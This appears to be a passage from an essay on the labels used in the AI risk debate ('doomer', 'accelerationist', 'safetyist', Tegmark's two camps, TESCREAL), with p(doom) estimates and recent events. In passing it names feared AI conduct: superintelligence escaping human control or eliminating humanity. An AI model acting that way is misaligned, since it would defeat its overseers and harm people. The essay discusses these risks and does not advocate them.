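Moving the threshold from 80% to 10% raises the number of doomers from one to four or five. If a doomer is anyone who thinks the problem is worth worrying about, MacAskill probably counts too. If the word means the researchers around MIRI, only Yudkowsky counts. If it means someone who holds the commenter's bundle of beliefs, the table can't show who counts, because a probability doesn't show how suddenly someone expects AI to become dangerous. If a doomer is someone who has given up, as in the climate debate, nobody in the table is known to be one. AISafety.info notes that even Yudkowsky and his colleagues think extinction is worth trying to prevent.

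Alexander himself used "doomer" in yet another sense in passing. He worried that his list made it look as if everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below, and explained that he had trouble thinking of "other doomers" famous enough to include. He evidently meant people above 50%, which narrowly excludes Karnofsky and excludes Alexander by a wide margin.

Bensinger's terms give each person a single description, whereas "doomer" gives several. They also show that Alexander was closer to Lifland than to Yudkowsky. The terms work less well for estimates that fall on or across the boundaries between bands. Aaronson's 2% is on a boundary, as is the top of Christiano's range, and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25% falls into two bands.

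Alexander's p(doom) has since moved onto a boundary too. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he puts it at 20%, exactly where "AGI-wary" meets "AGI-alarmed". He says his real figure is probably a few points higher if there is no international pause in AI development, and a few points lower once he allows for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20%, partly because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%, and admits he may be attached to 20% because it "doesn't sound too high or too low". On Bensinger's scale, a few points either way would change his label without any real change in his beliefs.

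His 20% is also only the chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity will want to. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, such as by serving a regime with abhorrent values. Assuming that AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed, the total risk of an existential catastrophe is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. That total clearly makes him AGI-alarmed, so his label still depends on which meaning of "doom" he has in mind.

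Between 2023 and 2026 Alexander's estimate fell from about 33% to 20%, yet by 2026 he was "nervously but committedly" supporting more activism for a pause. A probability scale would be a poor guide to who belongs to the political movement the commenter wanted to name. When the subject is a policy, naming the policy is simpler. "Supporters of a pause" is accurate and fairly short, and the campaigners who named their group Pause AI would have little reason to object to it. It rightly leaves out people who want regulation but no pause, because an argument against a pause may not apply to them.

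## "Accelerationist", "safetyist" and the picture of two sides

Campaigners for a pause often call their opponents "accelerationists", meaning people who want AI developed faster. Critics of the campaigners use "safetyist" for people who put AI safety first. If Bloom's objections to "doomer" are more than one side's complaint about an insult, they should also apply to these names wherever the names have the same faults.

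### A name its members chose

"Accelerationism" is older than the AI debate. Academic philosophers used it for the idea that intensifying capitalism could transform society, and white supremacists later used it for hastening society's collapse through violence. In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja said accelerationism was now "just a buzzword".

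Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the movement's thinking. Jezos and bayeslord argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy, so the universe favours futures with more intelligence and bigger civilisations. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to where they are useful, and they think regulators can't steer such a complex system because their models of it are too simple. They therefore think people should let the market find out what a new technology is good for. The founders want to follow the "will of the universe", and some of them expect minds to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

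One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the doctor believes the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. This is a good objection, since even if physics pushes things in some direction, it doesn't follow that we should help.

Bloom could hardly complain that outsiders imposed the name "e/acc". "Accelerationist" also refers to a policy, so accelerationists at least agree that AI should go faster, whereas doomers may agree on very little. But "e/acc" ties people's views to their identity. In *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a recorded conversation, Jezos recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety" and bonded over it. Someone who joined for that reason and later came to fear a catastrophe would have to side with the people the group enjoyed mocking. Graham warned about labels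 people give themselves, so his warning fits "e/acc" better than "doomer".

### A name from critics

"Safetyist" was in use by late 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. A forum post from around that time likened AI safetyists to Freemasons working their way into established institutions. In May 2025, Helen Toner, a former board member, was still telling readers that the dismissal was no "safetyist plot". Some people use the word without hostility, including at least one academic writing about how AI safety people get on with AI ethicists. But people don't seem keen to accept the label. A writer in the Roots of Progress newsletter protested, "I don't consider myself to be on the 'safetyist' side!" and called the choice between sides a false one.

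"Safetyist" implies that a person puts safety before everything else. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, thinks this misdescribes the people she knows. She describes them as early adopters of technology who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff, which would be odd if they were trying to eliminate risk.

Toner still thinks the critics have a point, and explains it with a distinction from a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel. "Dynamism" means constant experiment and competition, while "stasis" means a world regulated for stability and control. Many AI safety people have wanted very few leading AI projects, perhaps only one, and in 2023 many wanted governments to license the most advanced models. Toner considers such policies stasist. But she adds that a world where AI is in charge and humans are dead or powerless wouldn't be dynamic either, so a dynamist has reason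 to fear both these policies and an AI takeover. Her distinction works better than "safetyist" because she applies it mostly to policies, and one person can support both a stasist licensing scheme and dynamist protections for whistleblowers.

In his 2026 essay *2023*, named after the year in which he formed his views, Dean Ball wrote about the "tautological pattern of the AI safetyist mind". He meant people who say that a superintelligence could do anything because it's superintelligent. Some people do argue like this, but his phrase attributes a bad argument to a type of mind.

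The rest of Ball's case is much better. Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade. He would support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could go from today's knowledge to working nanotechnology overnight. He doesn't think so, because finding out how complex systems behave takes experiments that no amount of intelligence can replace. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, objects that an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful to wipe us out, only better than us. The two sides can argue about that without either label. When someone suggested softening the reply, its writer agreed to consider it but pointed out that Ball's way of talking about "the doomers" was mocking too.

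Ball also has a section headed "Why I am Not an Anti-Doomer, Either", because he thinks malicious uses of AI could be catastrophic and he won't promise that people will keep their jobs. When people describe the debate as having only two sides, he has to explain his view by denying that he belongs to either.

### When safety advocates do the naming

Safety advocates also use "accelerationist" for people who never joined e/acc. One critic of Anthropic called its founders "moderate accelerationists" because their decisions had sped AI up. This could mean that the founders thought human extinction caused by AI would be only somewhat bad, that they thought the benefits of speed could outweigh the harms, or that about half of what they did happened to speed AI up. Sacks counts the same company among the doomers.

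Defenders of accelerationists most resent the suggestion that accelerationists don't mind extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, called it a "horrifically disingenuous" smear and thought the main disagreement was over whether markets will make AI behave well by themselves. Jezos and bayeslord predict that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, so they aren't hoping for a dead universe. They also write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, which a critic may fairly find alarming. That is a reason to quote them rather than attribute the view to all accelerationists, since many people who want faster AI are hoping for new medicines and would be alarmed by it too.

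"AI risk denier" seems to be much rarer than "doomer", and a commenter on Bloom's post remembered it only from a meme. It echoes "climate change denier" and so implies that the science is settled and the person refuses to look at it. The science of AI risk is far from settled, given how widely the answers to the AI Impacts survey varied. The phrase is also vague. LeCun would presumably count as a denier, but it is hard to say whether Ball would, since he dismisses the risk of extinction and expects other disasters.

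Some of the language is harsher. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post, criticises activists who encourage powerful people to see each other as enemies. Its example is Yudkowsky telling Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. One commenter compared AI developers to a mad scientist experimenting on people without consent, and said that those who won't stop "absolutely are enemies". Another had no objection to telling developers that they are doing a bad thing, but thought it was a mistake to tell them they are bad people, because they might start to behave that way and others who could have persuaded them to change might not try. This is Bloom's identity argument applied to the people building AI, and it is at least as strong in their case.

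### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, tried to improve on the two-sided picture in October 2025. People often ask him, "Are you a boomer or a doomer?", a boomer being someone who wants to accelerate. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark complains that this treats everyone as either for AI or against it. He proposes a division within the AI safety community instead:

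- Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country had better build it first.
- Camp B doesn't want a race, because superintelligence might escape control, support a tyranny or kill everyone.

According to Tegmark, people in Camp A tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while people in Camp B want binding safety standards like those for medicines. People in Camp B can still want powerful AI for science and curing diseases.

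"Boomer or doomer" hides this disagreement. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many people who want to stop them signed it too. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed.

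Raymond Arnold, the colleague who had told Bloom about using "doomer", thought the distinction was roughly right but worried about "reifying the groups more into existence". Another commenter, echoing Graham, objected to asking readers in the title to pick a side when they could have considered a specific belief and kept their identity small. A defender of Tegmark replied that the old label, "AI safety", was the false grouping because it had lumped people trying to prevent superintelligence together with people trying to build it.

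Several commenters didn't fit into either camp. One wanted global coordination, with safety research in case coordination failed, and thought a fairly responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Another expected Camp B to lose and was working on ways to keep Camp A from killing everyone, while helping Camp B wherever it had a chance. An OpenAI employee refused to sign the 2025 statement because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and because a ban might drive the work into secrecy. Neither reason is an argument for racing, so whether someone signed is a less reliable guide to their camp than Tegmark suggests.

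An informal poll of 39 people on an effective altruism forum found a similar spread. 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now and 21% wanted one after some particular event or threshold. Another 31% preferred some other regulation, which could place them in either camp. 5% were neutral and 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, begins by dividing plans rather than people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can support both, and the writer thinks that even people with more faith in Plan 2 should fund Plan 1, because it has so much less money. The writer also feared that Tegmark's question would drive sincere supporters of Plan 2 closer to people who work on it for status. By that point, however, the post had also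 sorted people into a "Type 2" and a "Type 3".

Tegmark's post replaces the false division between people for and against AI as a whole with a weaker one, between people for and against banning superintelligence for now. The disagreement about a ban is real and has large consequences, but Tegmark sorts people into camps by their answer, although many of them agree about most other things. Asking people whether they support the ban would have drawn attention to the same disagreement without giving them a side to defend.

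### People who reject both sides

Tegmark's camps are arguing about superintelligence, as are doomers and accelerationists. Many critics of AI think this is the wrong subject. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, an essay from early 2026, argues that society should first deal with harm that AI is already doing, such as fake sexual images of real people, faulty facial recognition and court filings that cite invented cases. The essay sorts the debate into accelerationists, doomers, "cheerleaders" who spread the doomers' message, and sceptics like the writer.

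The writer suspects that the first two groups are the same. On this reasoning, if superintelligence would be unstoppable and nobody can enforce a ban everywhere, the only defence is to build it before an enemy does, so the doomers' warnings end up helping Silicon Valley. Companies do argue like this, as Tegmark's description of Camp A shows. But the argument doesn't follow from what the doomers believe, because building a superintelligence first doesn't protect anyone if nobody can control it.

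In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev add a third group to existential risk proponents and accelerationists: "critical AI scholars", who concentrate on present harms. These three groups still leave out people who worry about both present harms and future risks. AlgorithmWatch, for example, takes long-term risks seriously but doesn't want AGI to dominate the debate.

Critics of both familiar sides can see them as one. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. The term covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the two share assumptions that would puzzle most people, such as the belief that minds descended from ours should spread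 across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres assumes anyone who accepts one of the seven accepts them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The label helps explain what Yudkowsky and Andreessen both take for granted, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of them is right. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

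### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was injured. The authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing the device and then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn the building down. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

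Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) cites court documents that say the suspect had written about "our impending extinction", and its headline calls him an "AI doomer". OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) shares much of its text with Fortune's report, but its headline identifies him by the accusation instead.

Some people blamed the AI safety community. The argument for doing so is serious, because anyone who tells the public that a few companies are about to kill everyone should consider what a listener might do about it. Others answered, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves. The campaign group PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group. He had posted about 34 messages on its Discord forum, none of which explicitly called for violence,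 though one had been "ambiguous". Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said it wasn't appropriate to blame the community, but he thought it was time to work out how to stop people from developing extremist ideas inspired by the debate.

Covarrubias seems to be right on both points. People can be responsible for what they say, and for noticing when a member of their forum becomes dangerous, but "doomers" did neither as a group. In its wide sense, the word covers anyone who takes extinction by AI seriously, including Altman, who signed the 2023 statement. Anyone who blames doomers for the attack must mean something narrower, and could write "people who encouraged violence" instead.

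### The statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

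Verdon signed it, and so did Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", alongside several people whom Torres's acronym was meant to describe. The head of ControlAI, which *AI Doomer Doublethink* accuses of distracting people from present harms, also signed. So did the head of CeSIA, a French centre that the same essay recommends as a serious alternative. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

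Nobody could have predicted this list from the labels, because whether to trust Anthropic is a different question from whether to speed AI up. Someone who fears extinction can also sign because they object to the race, and someone who dislikes regulation can sign because they object to the lobbying. The labels still predict who disagrees with whom about the speed of AI. Three leaders of PauseAI and its branches also signed, and if Anthropic stopped building AI, they would presumably want its competitors to stop too, while Verdon would want those competitors to speed up.
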